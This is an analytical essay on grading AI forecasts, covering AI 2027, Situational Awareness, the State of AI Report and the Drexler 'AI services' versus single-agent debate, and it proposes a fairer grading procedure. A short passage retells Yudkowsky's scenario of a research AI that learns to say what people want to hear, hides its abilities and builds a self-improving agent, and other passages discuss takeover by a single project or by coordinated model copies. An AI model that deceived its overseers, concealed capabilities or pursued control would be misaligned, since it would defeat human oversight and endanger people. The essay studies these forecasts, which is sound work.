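Readers questioned other marks. One thought that models being "frequently updated" to newer versions should mean they learn daily or weekly, and gave the item a B or B-minus. Kokotajlo answered that continual learning arrives in the story only in early 2027. That settles the matter, because the rest of a text is good evidence of what a phrase in it means. Another reader disputed that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. That claim relied on OpenAI and Anthropic having raised their own risk levels. But Anthropic had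 said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which is a precaution and so weaker evidence than a measured ability.

The item closest to a prediction about form was inaccurate. AI 2027 had OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind, but the graders put the real lead at 0 to 2 months. One reader doubted that any single company led, because different companies were ahead in different areas.

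### Outside trackers and the August grading

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and estimated that reality was about one month behind them. August was only four months after the scenario's publication, so a one-month delay means that four months of predicted progress took five, or 80% of the predicted pace. The same result sounds much better when described as "one month late" than as "20% slow".

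*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of the total, or 61% if the untestable predictions are left out and 87% if the emerging ones are left out too. The tracker's maintainer concedes that most predictions about capabilities are running behind, but only four predictions are listed as behind, so "emerging" may include some that are late.

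According to the tracker, risks have arrived earlier than the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before an AI does so in the scenario. The tracker has no connection with the scenario's authors, but it uses their February grading as one of its reference points, so its results are not fully independent of theirs.

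The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of the rise may come from dropping the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which the scenario had predicted badly, and the computing figures for late 2025. Dropping them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a grade of the whole forecast should include them.

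The August grading also recorded new misses. The section "China Wakes Up" has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed more prominent than a year earlier, but they kept the bad grade. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published a further update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is a new forecast of an event that is not yet due.

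### Scorecards for Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and would set off a contest between the United States and China. Jamie Harris evaluated it in *How did Leopold do?* (2026) and judged AI revenue to be the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest estimate Harris found was $60 billion.

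A reader objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two and that it was not yet April, and Harris agreed that the rating was a bit harsh. The reader had a good point about the date, because $60 billion would become $100 billion in about four months if revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, as the combined revenue of three leading companies did in 2025. The proper grade in March was "not yet due, currently behind".

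Another reader then built a scorecard that is updated as evidence comes in. By mid-2026 it listed three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. Chinese developers were instead releasing such models a few months behind the best. The very best models did stay private, and a defender could say that Aschenbrenner meant only that. The grader rejected this reading because his policy advice, to guard models as state secrets, depends on the broader claim. The grader also said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months, lasting for two generations of models, would reopen the verdict.

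### Half credit in the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and later grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The score is 48% (33/69) if only hits count, 57% (39.5/69) with half credit for partials, and 67% with full credit.

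A partial grade means the prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The event may have been the wrong size, the trend may have come through a different company, or a number may have fallen just short. For example, one prediction was that a US backlash against data centres would affect the 2026 elections. The backlash became a campaign issue, but the State of AI Report gave the prediction only partial credit because the backlash also had to affect the results.

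Giving every partial half credit is simple and stops graders from arguing over each case, but it treats very different errors alike. Naming the wrong company is a serious mistake for an investor, but hardly matters to someone who wants to know what form AI will take. The rule matters most when partials are common. The 2025 predictions had 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, so the score is 20%, 45% or 70% depending on whether partials get no credit, half credit or full credit. The authors grade their own work and advise readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". Weighting by category changed the *AI 2027* result a lot but has little effect here. For the predictions up to 2024, averaging across the nine topics gives about 58%, while averaging across individual predictions gives 59%.

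They grade deadlines strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked this a miss in 2019 and have kept it as one, although chips were central to the conflict by 2022. They also argue that 50% is the wrong standard because most of their predictions concern unusual events. They are probably right, but as with Kahn and Wiener's list, we can't judge how good 48% is without probabilities or rival forecasts.

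### Questions fixed beforehand

Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Like Tetlock, the organisers set the questions in advance. The table compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
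| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon revised to 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did fairly well on most benchmarks, but they predicted only about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models were 60%, 30% and 65% for three kinds of risk, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much.

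Fixing the questions did not remove every problem. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its framework, so a fourth risk question had no answer. The organisers also supplied a revenue figure that was months out of date. Epoch AI calculates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion, but even a forecaster who tripled that would have said $19.2 billion. These faults are at least visible, and they affected all the forecasters alike.

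The survey also provides a baseline for *AI 2027*. Its respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores too, so the scenario's worst benchmark error was common among people who followed AI closely. On revenue, they expected three companies to reach a combined $16 billion, while *AI 2027* predicted $18 billion for a single company. OpenAI alone reached about $20 billion. *AI 2027* was written a few months after the survey and may have had better figures to draw on, but its revenue forecast was clearly more accurate than the respondents'.

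None of the survey's questions covered how AI would be organised, or whether people would use it as a tool or an agent. Its organisers had to choose things that someone could measure a year later. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings when his story reached that point.

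## AI services or a single agent: the predictions and the competing verdicts

The forecasts that are easiest to grade, such as the revenue figures in *AI 2027*, are mostly about how fast AI advances. The best-known texts about the form AI would take are older and give hardly any dates or probabilities. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, some readers of those texts began to say that it had vindicated the single-agent view, and others that it had vindicated AI services. Drexler also reviewed his own report and found that much of it had held up. Each verdict depends on a particular reading of what the two sides had written.

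### What Drexler wrote in 2019

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) challenged the usual picture of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, as a mind that has its own goals and becomes powerful by rewriting itself. He started from how people already built AI. Researchers were using AI systems for more and more of their own work, such as searching for good designs and preparing training data. If AI can take over any human task, he argued, it can eventually take over every task in AI research, and progress could then reach a pace with "no obvious limits". The improvement would happen in a research process made up of many systems, rather than inside one system.

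Drexler called general-purpose agents that transform themselves "potential (and potentially dangerous) products" of AI development, but not components of it, so his claim allows for someone building one. The claim applies only to agents of that kind, because he counted ordinary agents as one kind of service. A grader who shortened it to "agents will play no part in AI development" would misstate it and treat every coding agent as a refutation.

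Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. The word "intelligent" can describe a child who learns quickly or an expert who is already skilled. An expert who lost the ability to form new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. The two abilities are hard to separate in people, but a company can train an AI system, stop the training, and release a version that never changes. He thought this made AI easier to control, since a fixed system is more predictable than one that keeps learning.

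The table gives his wording on these and other subjects, with the report's section numbers in brackets. The last column sorts the claims by what a grader could do with them.

| Subject | Drexler's wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive improvement (1, 10) | "R&D automation dissociates recursive improvement from AI agency" | Forecast about how AI will speed up its own development |
| Learning (2) | "Learning and competence are separable in principle and practice" | Description of practice in 2019, and a claim about what is possible |
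| Value of AGI agents (12) | "AGI agents offer no compelling value" | Judgement of usefulness, which implies a forecast about demand |
| Complexity (13) | "AGI-agent models entail greater complexity than CAIS" | Engineering claim about which design is simpler |
| Composition (17, 38) | "Broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused competencies" | Design advice, which implies that developers will have reason to follow it |
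| Strategic decisions (27) | "Competitive pressures provide little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems" | Forecast about incentives |

Drexler addressed the mixture of forecast and advice himself in section 4. He wrote that the services model describes patterns that were already emerging, and he recommended that developers deliberately stick to them because he considered them practical and safe. He thought it fortunate that the description and the advice agreed, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow them down.

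Only some of Drexler's claims can be graded as predictions. AI developers were already offering services such as translation and face recognition in 2019, so saying so earns no credit as a prediction. The claim that services could grow to cover nearly every task at a superhuman level is about what is possible, and AI development has not yet reached the point where it could fail. The advice to stay with services is not a forecast. The remaining claims, about what developers would find simpler, cheaper and more useful, can turn out wrong. If general agents prove easy to build and profitable to sell, then Drexler misjudged the incentives, whether or not his advice was good.

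Some sentences are hard to sort even this way. Drexler expected that services as different as translation, theorem proving and military strategy "will or readily could" run as substantially distinct computer systems. A single model that both translates and proves theorems counts against him if we grade "will", but not if we grade "readily could", since a company could still build a separate translator. He added that the architecture of complex services would be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which rules out only the two extremes.

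Readers had trouble understanding the report from the start. Richard Ngo, a sceptic, discussed the model with Drexler several times and revised his summary after Drexler commented on drafts. He still warned in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he had probably misrepresented Drexler in places. Hindsight therefore does not explain all of the 2023 disagreements about what Drexler meant.

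### An early attempt to find testable predictions

In March 2019 a user of the forum LessWrong asked for the boldest predictions CAIS made about the next ten years. The user meant predictions with a decent chance of coming true under CAIS and the lowest chance under rival views, which is a good description of predictions with a high likelihood ratio.

One reader guessed that Drexler would give a 15% chance that AI research would move away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, might say 25%. If these guesses are right and the field has not moved away by 2029, Drexler will have given that outcome 85% and the institute 75%, so the result favours Drexler only slightly.

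A better proposal concerned the order of events. Its author listed difficult jobs such as lawyer, doctor, engineer and chief executive. A job would count as automatable once a public AI service let a skilled person do it in less than a quarter of the usual time, or let an untrained person do it in about the usual time. The author predicted that over 75% of the jobs would become automatable before 75% of the wait for a single superhuman AGI had passed. If that AGI arrived in 2039, twenty years after the question, services would have to meet that threshold by 2034. Another reader objected that the difference could be trivial, since a two-year wait would require services to be only six months ahead.

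The order matters because Drexler committed himself to it in the report's abstract, where he wrote that self-modifying agents would probably emerge in a world that already had general capabilities at a superintelligent level. This is one of his clearest forecasts about the form AI would take, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone builds such an agent safely. But the 75% figures came from a reader, so missing them would not show that Drexler was wrong.

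### What the single-agent side wrote

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world. It might then create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If the rise took decades, several projects would probably keep pace. Bostrom thought a slow rise less likely, but he gave a chapter to worlds with many competing AIs.

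Bostrom also left more room for Drexler's picture than later summaries suggest. One of his three forms of superintelligence is collective superintelligence, a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. He noted that tighter integration could eventually turn such a system into one unified mind. On this account, unification is a matter of degree, and Bostrom gave no point at which a group of systems becomes an agent.

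In the 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", the independent writer Gwern Branwen responded to proposals like Karnofsky's that AI should be a tool. He argued that agents would beat such tools for two reasons. They would be worth more, because a business whose AI waits for human approval will lose to one whose AI acts at once. They would also be more intelligent, because a system that has learned to choose good actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to think, and when to look something up.

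Gwern's second argument shows that the two sides were describing the same practices in different terms from early on. His examples of useful agency include AI that chooses a neural network's design and training settings. Drexler listed searching for network designs and training settings among the AI services that developers already used. A program that tries thousands of designs and keeps the best is choosing actions, and it is also doing a limited job for a client, so an increase in such programs would not have favoured either man.

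In a 2017 Facebook comment, Yudkowsky noted that prediction is hard, then gave a concrete version of the single-agent story. In his story, a company trains a research AI made of several neural networks. The AI misbehaves, and its makers patch each fault until it seems to obey. By then it has learned what people want to hear. As the company scales it up, a part with its own goals begins to hide its abilities. That part builds another agent, which improves itself, and the outcome destroys everything people value.

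These texts make separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. If companies find agents more profitable than tools, that supports Gwern's claim but is weak evidence about whether one project will dominate the world. If one company gained a large lead, that would support part of Bostrom's argument without showing that its AI had hidden goals. Gwern's claim is the easiest to check because it concerns what sells, while Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's claims mostly concern systems more powerful than any that existed when readers graded those claims.

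### The missing foundation models

In June 2023 Matthew Barnett wrote on LessWrong that he still agreed with much of Drexler's report, perhaps even its core. But he thought it had missed foundation models, which companies train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He had understood CAIS to mean that people would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, though he admitted that Drexler might not have intended this.

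He used invented prices to show why the difference matters. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating translation, box stacking and driving would then cost $3 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the same three tasks would cost $1.002 trillion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but each later one is a thousand times cheaper with the general model. Automation could then arrive in one large jump instead of spreading slowly from task to task.

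Barnett also concluded that only a few firms could afford to train the best general models, so AI development would be highly concentrated. Most of the important AIs would be derived from the same few models, and could inherit their faults. He still expected some specialisation, because large general models cost more to run. For example, a company might shrink its translation model as far as it could, but keep an AI chief executive as general as possible.

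One reader replied that Barnett's impression did not follow from the text, since Drexler had devoted section 21 to arguing that a system with a narrow job can have broad knowledge. Barnett answered that his point was about costs. He thought the new development was that one expensive model could be economical to use for almost every task, not that AIs would know a lot about the world. Barnett has the stronger argument, because a translation system with broad knowledge still only translates. Drexler's own expectation of "substantially distinct" systems is also close to what Barnett had called merely a vibe.

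Another reader thought the problem went deeper and asked who would decide which services to create. If the general model decides, the result looks like an economy planned by one AI. If the company that made the model decides, it has to become enormous to cover ten thousand uses. If every business decides for itself, some will let the model act autonomously, as people were already trying to do with GPT-4. The reader thought a mixture was likely, but that none of these was quite the peaceful world of bounded services.

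Barnett thought Drexler could be forgiven for the omission because researchers had begun adapting general language models to specific tasks only months before the report came out, and OpenAI published GPT-2 the month after. It is fair to judge Drexler against what was known at the time, and doing so reduces the blame, but it doesn't change what a reader of the report would have expected.

### One system or millions of copies

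Near the end of his post, Barnett credited Drexler with some correct predictions. One was that the world would contain millions of AIs rather than one giant system that "acts as a unified entity". A commenter disagreed, and the two argued about that sentence at length.

The commenter said that AI was moving towards one huge system, that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's readers would have expected, and that Yudkowsky's 2017 comment now looked more prophetic than the CAIS report. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was certainly more general than earlier systems, but asked why that made it more unified. He had meant a single agent that takes over from humanity when he wrote of one huge system. If some future GPT did take over, he expected millions of copies to form a coalition.

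The commenter answered that Yudkowsky had never denied that an AI could copy itself. In stories about a single agent, there are many copies, but they cooperate so well that it makes sense to call them one. The commenter said the copies of GPT-4 were identical, with the same memories from training, nearly the same values and no internal factions. Drexler had described a modular world, in which people would combine AI services as they combine products and businesses. The commenter said the field had instead come to be dominated by three big laboratories with three big models.

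Barnett agreed that identical copies were a significant point against Drexler and that GPT-4 was not very modular. But he argued that GPT-4 did not plot or work with its other copies towards long-term goals, and was "just a bounded service, which is exactly what Drexler was talking about". The commenter called the original sentence false, arguing that there were millions of AIs only in the trivial sense of many copies, and a handful in the sense that mattered. The commenter added that companies sold GPT-4 as a service for business reasons and were already moving towards agents.

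Barnett then argued that the copies of GPT-4 did not act together as one entity the way the billions of cells in a human brain do. He admitted that "unified entity" had been ambiguous, but pointed out that the commenter had called his claim false rather than misleading.

The commenter then accused Barnett of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and, when challenged, defending a weaker one as though it were the same. The bold claim would be that AIs will have different values and memories, fight among themselves, or form an ecosystem of modular services. The weak one would be that they will not literally be one giant brain. Barnett asked which position he was supposed to have abandoned. He added that prompts could change a copy's values, and that nobody had yet watched large groups of copies work together, so it was speculation to say they would not form factions.

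The charge is only partly fair. Barnett's original sentence was about a system that "acts as" one entity, and most of his replies were also about behaviour. But under the reading he defended, Drexler deserves almost no credit. No one on the single-agent side had predicted that an AI would be acting as one entity to take over the world by June 2023, so the absence of such an AI could hardly count as a success for anyone else. Drexler would have deserved credit if the prediction meant a world of many different AIs, but Barnett had already made concessions on that reading.

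The commenter's position changed too. It began as a claim about where AI was heading and what GPT-4 already was. The commenter later granted that GPT-4 was not plotting anything, but said that if it did, it would do so as a unified entity. That may be right, but a grader in 2023 could not have marked the prediction correct because its condition had not been met. The commenter acknowledged this, explaining that there were no factions yet because AIs were not doing much on their own.

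They did find a prediction they could test. The commenter said that a world with millions of different versions of the biggest models, owned by different companies, would be somewhat like Drexler's forecast, but saw no sign that it was coming. Barnett agreed that concrete forecasts were worth making, and the commenter suggested making a bet and revisiting the question in two years. The exchange ended with an offer of both a call and a bet, but no terms.

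The commenter also gave Drexler "significant credit" for having long forecast a singularity, or runaway technological change, in 2026. This credit came in 2023, three years before the forecast date. Even a careful critic can credit a prediction too early when it matches their own expectations.

### One floor of DeepMind

Another reader thought that both Barnett and his critics had misread CAIS as a prediction about how many companies would control AI. This reader remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of the DeepMind building. If that is what Drexler meant, the existence of three laboratories with three big models is not evidence against him.

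Barnett replied that CAIS was compatible with concentration but did not imply it, while foundation models made concentration nearly certain. He therefore called this an update to the CAIS model, not a contradiction of it.

The remark about DeepMind is a recollection of a conversation, so it is weaker evidence than the report, but the report fits it. Drexler contrasted improvement in "distributed systems" with self-improvement inside a single agent, and software engineers call a system distributed when its parts run on different machines, whoever owns them. On this reading, CAIS predicts neither concentration nor competition among AI companies, so his defenders can't dismiss concentration as evidence against it and still cite competition as evidence for it.

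### How Drexler graded himself

Drexler reviewed the report himself on the same forum in July 2023, going through most of it section by section. He thought his abstract model of how people develop and organise AI fitted reality "quite well", although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

He found the clearest support for his distinction between learning and competence. Language models learn a great deal by predicting text, without acting in the world, and companies then release fixed versions. On recursive improvement, he pointed to developers who used language models to produce training data for other language models. He also noted that the fast, nearly self-sustaining research he had discussed in 2019 had not happened yet.

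His main concession was that he had "envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", whereas a single general technology could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He also accepted that language models had shown that one system could have very broad abilities, which undercut "significantly (but not decisively)" his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He thought that "so far, we seem to be in an AI-services world", but that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. He now expected people to build them, although he still saw no compelling reason to want them.

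Drexler reconciled the concession with his model by arguing that generality makes specialisation easier. A company can adapt a general model to one job with extra training or a well-chosen prompt, and he noted that developers were linking different models together in larger systems. This is a good account of how people used GPT-4, but it reverses the mechanism in his report. He had predicted that broad ability would come from combining focused services, whereas in 2023 the focused services came from a broad model. A grader has to decide how much the mechanism matters, as with Kokotajlo's prediction that agents would learn from games.

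The review has two weaknesses as grading. First, Drexler commented on short summaries of each section, drafted by ChatGPT, rather than on the original wording. The summary of section 3 contains advice to think about services but omits the sentence where he expected distinct systems for distinct services. He conceded that point in his comment, so he was not hiding it, but someone who read only the summary would not know how clearly he had written it. Second, he skipped sections 26 to 37 because he considered them outside his focus or too broad and forward-looking. These include section 27, on whether competition would push people to hand strategic decisions to AI, which makes one of the few claims in the report that events could plainly contradict.

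Drexler also made new forecasts. He thought it very likely that the best general language systems would use several models, even for tasks that only involve language. He also expected the most versatile services to become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents", built to be easier for people to direct and correct. If that happens, a customer may not be able to tell whether Drexler's services or his opponents' agent has arrived, because the difference would lie in how the system works inside and who can stop it.

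### Whether he can anticipate without predicting

Drexler went further in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, the later retrospective on his essays, saying that his framework "anticipated this direction". As evidence, he wrote that systems made of several components had become dominant and that coordinating them had become a central problem. He also saw what people called agentic AI mostly as a way to organise work on set tasks. He described the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature", because companies copy many models across many machines and use them in thousands of different roles.

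He denies that the work was "an exercise in prediction," since his method is to start from a good outcome and work backwards to what it would require. He says he doesn't know which possibilities will become real, when, or through whose choices, and he allows that someone may yet build a unified agent. He thinks people who can affect the result should compare their options and leave estimating the odds to spectators.

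Drexler's denial that he is making predictions makes sense for most of what he writes, since an engineer can show that a bridge would stand without predicting that anyone will build it. But "anticipated" implies foresight, and a claim deserves credit for foresight only if it could have been wrong. If Drexler would have counted it as evidence against his framework had one huge model, with no other components around it, come to do nearly all useful AI work, then he made a prediction about direction and can fairly point to the rise of compound systems. Compound systems don't support him if he would have answered that "technical paths may differ", as he writes near the end of the essay.

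Both statements can therefore be true if they cover different claims, but he cannot use "anticipated" for the developments that fit and "not prediction" for those that don't. He was more careful on this point in Section 4 of his 2019 report than in the later essay, because he separated what he was describing from what he was recommending.

Drexler wrote that AI had "continued" to move in this direction during the two years of the series, so by his own account the trend was already under way when he began, which also limits how much he can claim. His main evidence that compound systems dominate is an article from Berkeley's AI research group, published in February 2024. The retrospective mentions a model released in November 2025, so the series was at most a few months old when other people described the trend. Any credit for anticipating it has to rest on the 2019 report, which also contained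 the expectation of specialised systems that he later withdrew.

According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler also leaves underexplored when people might still want agents and how concentrated economic power will become. Barnett and his critics were arguing about exactly these questions, so Drexler's framework can't have settled them in advance.

### Facts, meanings and levels of description

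Some of the dispute is about facts, so later evidence can bear on it. Drexler thought that general agents would add little value once good services existed, while Gwern thought that businesses with agents would beat those without. A reader of Drexler's 2023 review suggested that Gwern might be right even if Drexler's reasoning about the economy is sound, because someone who only wants money would pay a great deal for an AI that earns it without supervision, whether or not it produces anything useful. Barnett and the commenter also disagreed about whether running costs would push companies towards many specialised versions of a model, and whether copies that worked together would develop conflicts.

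More of the 2023 argument was about the word "unified". The table lists the senses that Barnett and the commenter used, and which view each sense favoured when applied to GPT-4.

| Sense of "unified" | GPT-4 in mid-2023 | Which view it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy is the same model | True of copies of the same version | Single agent |
| Copies share values | Mostly, though prompts could change them | Single agent, less clearly |
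| Copies share memories | They shared what they had learned in training, but not their separate conversations | Depends on which memories count |
| The system is not modular | Both agreed that it was not very modular | Single agent |
| Copies have no factions | Hardly tested, because copies seldom worked together | Neither |
| Copies pursue a common goal | No sign of it | Services, but almost nobody had predicted it so soon |

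A grader can reach whichever verdict they want by picking one row, without getting any facts wrong. A later calculation by Kokotajlo shows how far apart the counts can be. He imagined one to five companies, each with one to three leading AIs and a million running copies of each AI, and concluded that about ten minds would decide almost everything. The top of his ranges gives 15 models and 15 million copies. A grader could count the models and call that a handful of AIs, or count the running copies and say that Drexler was right about the millions.

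"Service" has shifted in a similar way. Drexler defined services as tasks performed for a client, who could be a person or another program. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, an index of the forum's posts on the subject, narrows the definition by adding limits on results, resources and time. By that definition, the opposite of a service is an agent that carries out open-ended goals for an unlimited period. An AI that runs a customer's shop for as long as the shop exists is a service by Drexler's definition, but probably not by LessWrong's. Drexler also called general intelligence an "open-ended service" for developing new services, which is hard to fit into the narrower definition. A defender of CAIS who uses the broad definition can count nearly every commercial AI agent as a success, but this reduces the prediction to little more than the claim that people will sell useful AI.

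The two sides also described different things. The commenter mostly described the models, which were few and general, while Barnett and Drexler mostly described what the models did for customers, which was varied and limited. Both descriptions of GPT-4 were accurate. Drexler can say that he chose in advance to focus on services, because the title of section 3 includes the instruction to "focus on services, not implementations". But his claims about complexity, about composing focused competencies and about distinct systems are all about implementation, so a defender who judges the report only by its claims about services has to leave them out.

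The single-agent side has the opposite difficulty. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about what a powerful AI would do, and the number of separate models matters only if it affects that. The commenter answered that copies of one model would have the same goals, and so would act together once they acted at all. This argument is reasonable, but it is a forecast of how AI will behave, based on a fact about how companies build it.

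The two sides may also be talking about different periods. Drexler wrote mainly about the path to very advanced AI, and Bostrom about what could happen at the end of it. If AI services spread through the whole economy, and a single agent then emerged and took control, events would follow the order Drexler forecast and end in the outcome Bostrom feared.

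## A procedure for fair grading

The readers who argued about AI services in 2023 had no agreed rules, so each could choose the meaning of "unified" or "service" that suited their side. Graders in the other cases had rules, but almost all of them used different ones.

| Case | Who graded | Text sampled | Vague items | Partial credit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list | Eight experts | All 100 items | Each judge chose a reading | None | None |
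| Kurzweil's predictions | Kurzweil, volunteers, a programmer | Whole chapters, or a list on Wikipedia | "Cannot decide", or the grader's own reading | From generous to none | None |
| Science fiction writers and futurists | Contractors, a programmer | A third of the writers' nonfiction, or parts of books | Outside the main score | None in the main scores | Difficulty ratings made afterwards |
| Tetlock's experts | Tetlock | Every answer to set questions | Possible answers fixed in advance | Several adjustments, compared | Equal chances, past frequencies, statistical models |
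| Hanson and Yudkowsky | A blogger | One book, partly skimmed | In a separate group of harder claims | Informal weighing | The rival's view |
| Kokotajlo's two scenarios | The authors and outside readers | Every claim then due | Sometimes judged "in spirit" | Half marks, or a pace multiplier | Mostly none |
| AI services or a single agent | Drexler and forum readers | Summaries and disputed sentences | No rule | No rule | Remarks about what people knew in 2019 |

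Of these graders, only Tetlock settled what the predictions meant before anyone knew the outcomes. The others already knew the outcomes, and they usually knew whose forecast they were grading. Few had a baseline from the period.

Each step below would have prevented an error in at least one of these cases. Experiments support hiding who made a claim and making graders consider the opposite outcome. The methods for measuring agreement and combining evidence are standard statistics. The other steps are proposals, and nobody has tested whether graders who follow them reach better verdicts.

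### Turning a text into a list of claims

The grader should first save the exact wording of the text, with its footnotes and date, so that a later explanation can't replace the prediction. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a correct prediction made in 1999 about 2009 is much more impressive than a correct reinterpretation of that prediction made in 2008. The grader should also name the version being graded, since an error in a published graph led to two different grades for *AI 2027* on one measure.

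Graders should also decide early how late an event can be and still count. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 accepted anything that had come true by 2011, because he had plainly chosen 2009 as a round ten years from 1999. That allowance was fair because it applied to every prediction.

Next, the grader should search the whole document for claims, or a random selection of its pages if it is too long. This prevents hand-picked lists of failures like those that Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's critics drew up. A second searcher can catch claims that the first missed. The grader in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* found 33 predictions in Kokotajlo's essay and then had an AI model search it too. The grader accepted 23 of the 29 predictions the model listed. The grader had missed two of those 23, including one in a passage that contained the word "predict".

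Such figures also give a rough estimate of how many predictions both searchers missed. If the model's other 21 predictions were all on the grader's list, the grader had found 21 of the model's 23, or 91%. If the grader found the same share of all the predictions in the essay, the essay contains about 33/0.91, or 36. The two searchers together found 35, so they missed about one. This estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of passage.

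The grader then labels each claim as a forecast, a recommendation or a conditional claim, because each type needs a different test. Drexler's report contains all three.

Some claims are only implicit in a text. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding a word. His argument puts no limit on what computers can do, but Armstrong and colleagues used the intuitions behind it to derive a prediction that, other things being equal, a team that builds AI from brain-like parts should be more likely to succeed than a team that copies the functions of the mind. Searle might have rejected that prediction. A grader should mark such claims as inferred and score them separately, since a miss may be the grader's mistake rather than the author's.

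Graders need a rule for splitting passages that make several claims. One workable rule is to split off a part only if it could be false while the rest is true and an informed reader of the time could have doubted it. Kurzweil's remark that local roads would stay mostly conventional fails the second test, so it would no longer count as a correct half of his prediction about intelligent roads.

The number of claims found in a passage can still vary between attempts. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov, and it found between 6 and 17 with the same settings. The grader can reduce the effect of this variation by giving each passage a total weight of one, divided equally among its claims.

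Graders often work from a paraphrase of a prediction, and a supporter of each side should approve it before anyone uses it. Barnett and his critic argued at length about whether AI was "a unified entity" because they had never agreed on what the phrase meant. Before judging Kahn and Wiener overconfident, Muehlhauser asked a colleague to check that he had interpreted their level of confidence reasonably. This was a weaker check, because the colleague's job was not to defend them, and a defender might have argued harder for the milder reading. Supporters should argue only from the original text and other documents of the time. If they can't agree on a paraphrase, the grader should grade both versions and report both results.

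### Writing the criteria

Someone must then write down what would make each claim true or false, before looking up what happened. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually, commonly or sometimes Y, or that it was Y at least once. A grader could restate Kurzweil's claim that cables would be disappearing as "most printers sold in 2009 connect without a cable". Two graders who agreed on the sales figures would then have to give it the same grade.

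Ideally, the people who write the criteria do not know who made the claim. The best evidence for this precaution comes from medicine. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Most of the outcomes required judgement, as grading a prediction does, but this is evidence from a different field.

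The author of a famous text is hard to hide, though changing names and distinctive terms helps. For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the assessor imagine the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber wrote the prediction, and check that the assessment stays the same. In a dispute between two views, the grader can ask whether a sentence would still pass if the other side had written it.

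A similar instruction has worked well in experiments. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies of whether it deters murder. People tend to find more fault with a study that contradicts their views. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased reduced this bias much less than telling them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

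Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that considering how they would have explained the opposite result reduced people's hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Graders should not try to list too many alternatives, however. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported that people asked to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people asked to list two. Thinking of ten is hard, and the difficulty seems to make the real outcome feel inevitable.

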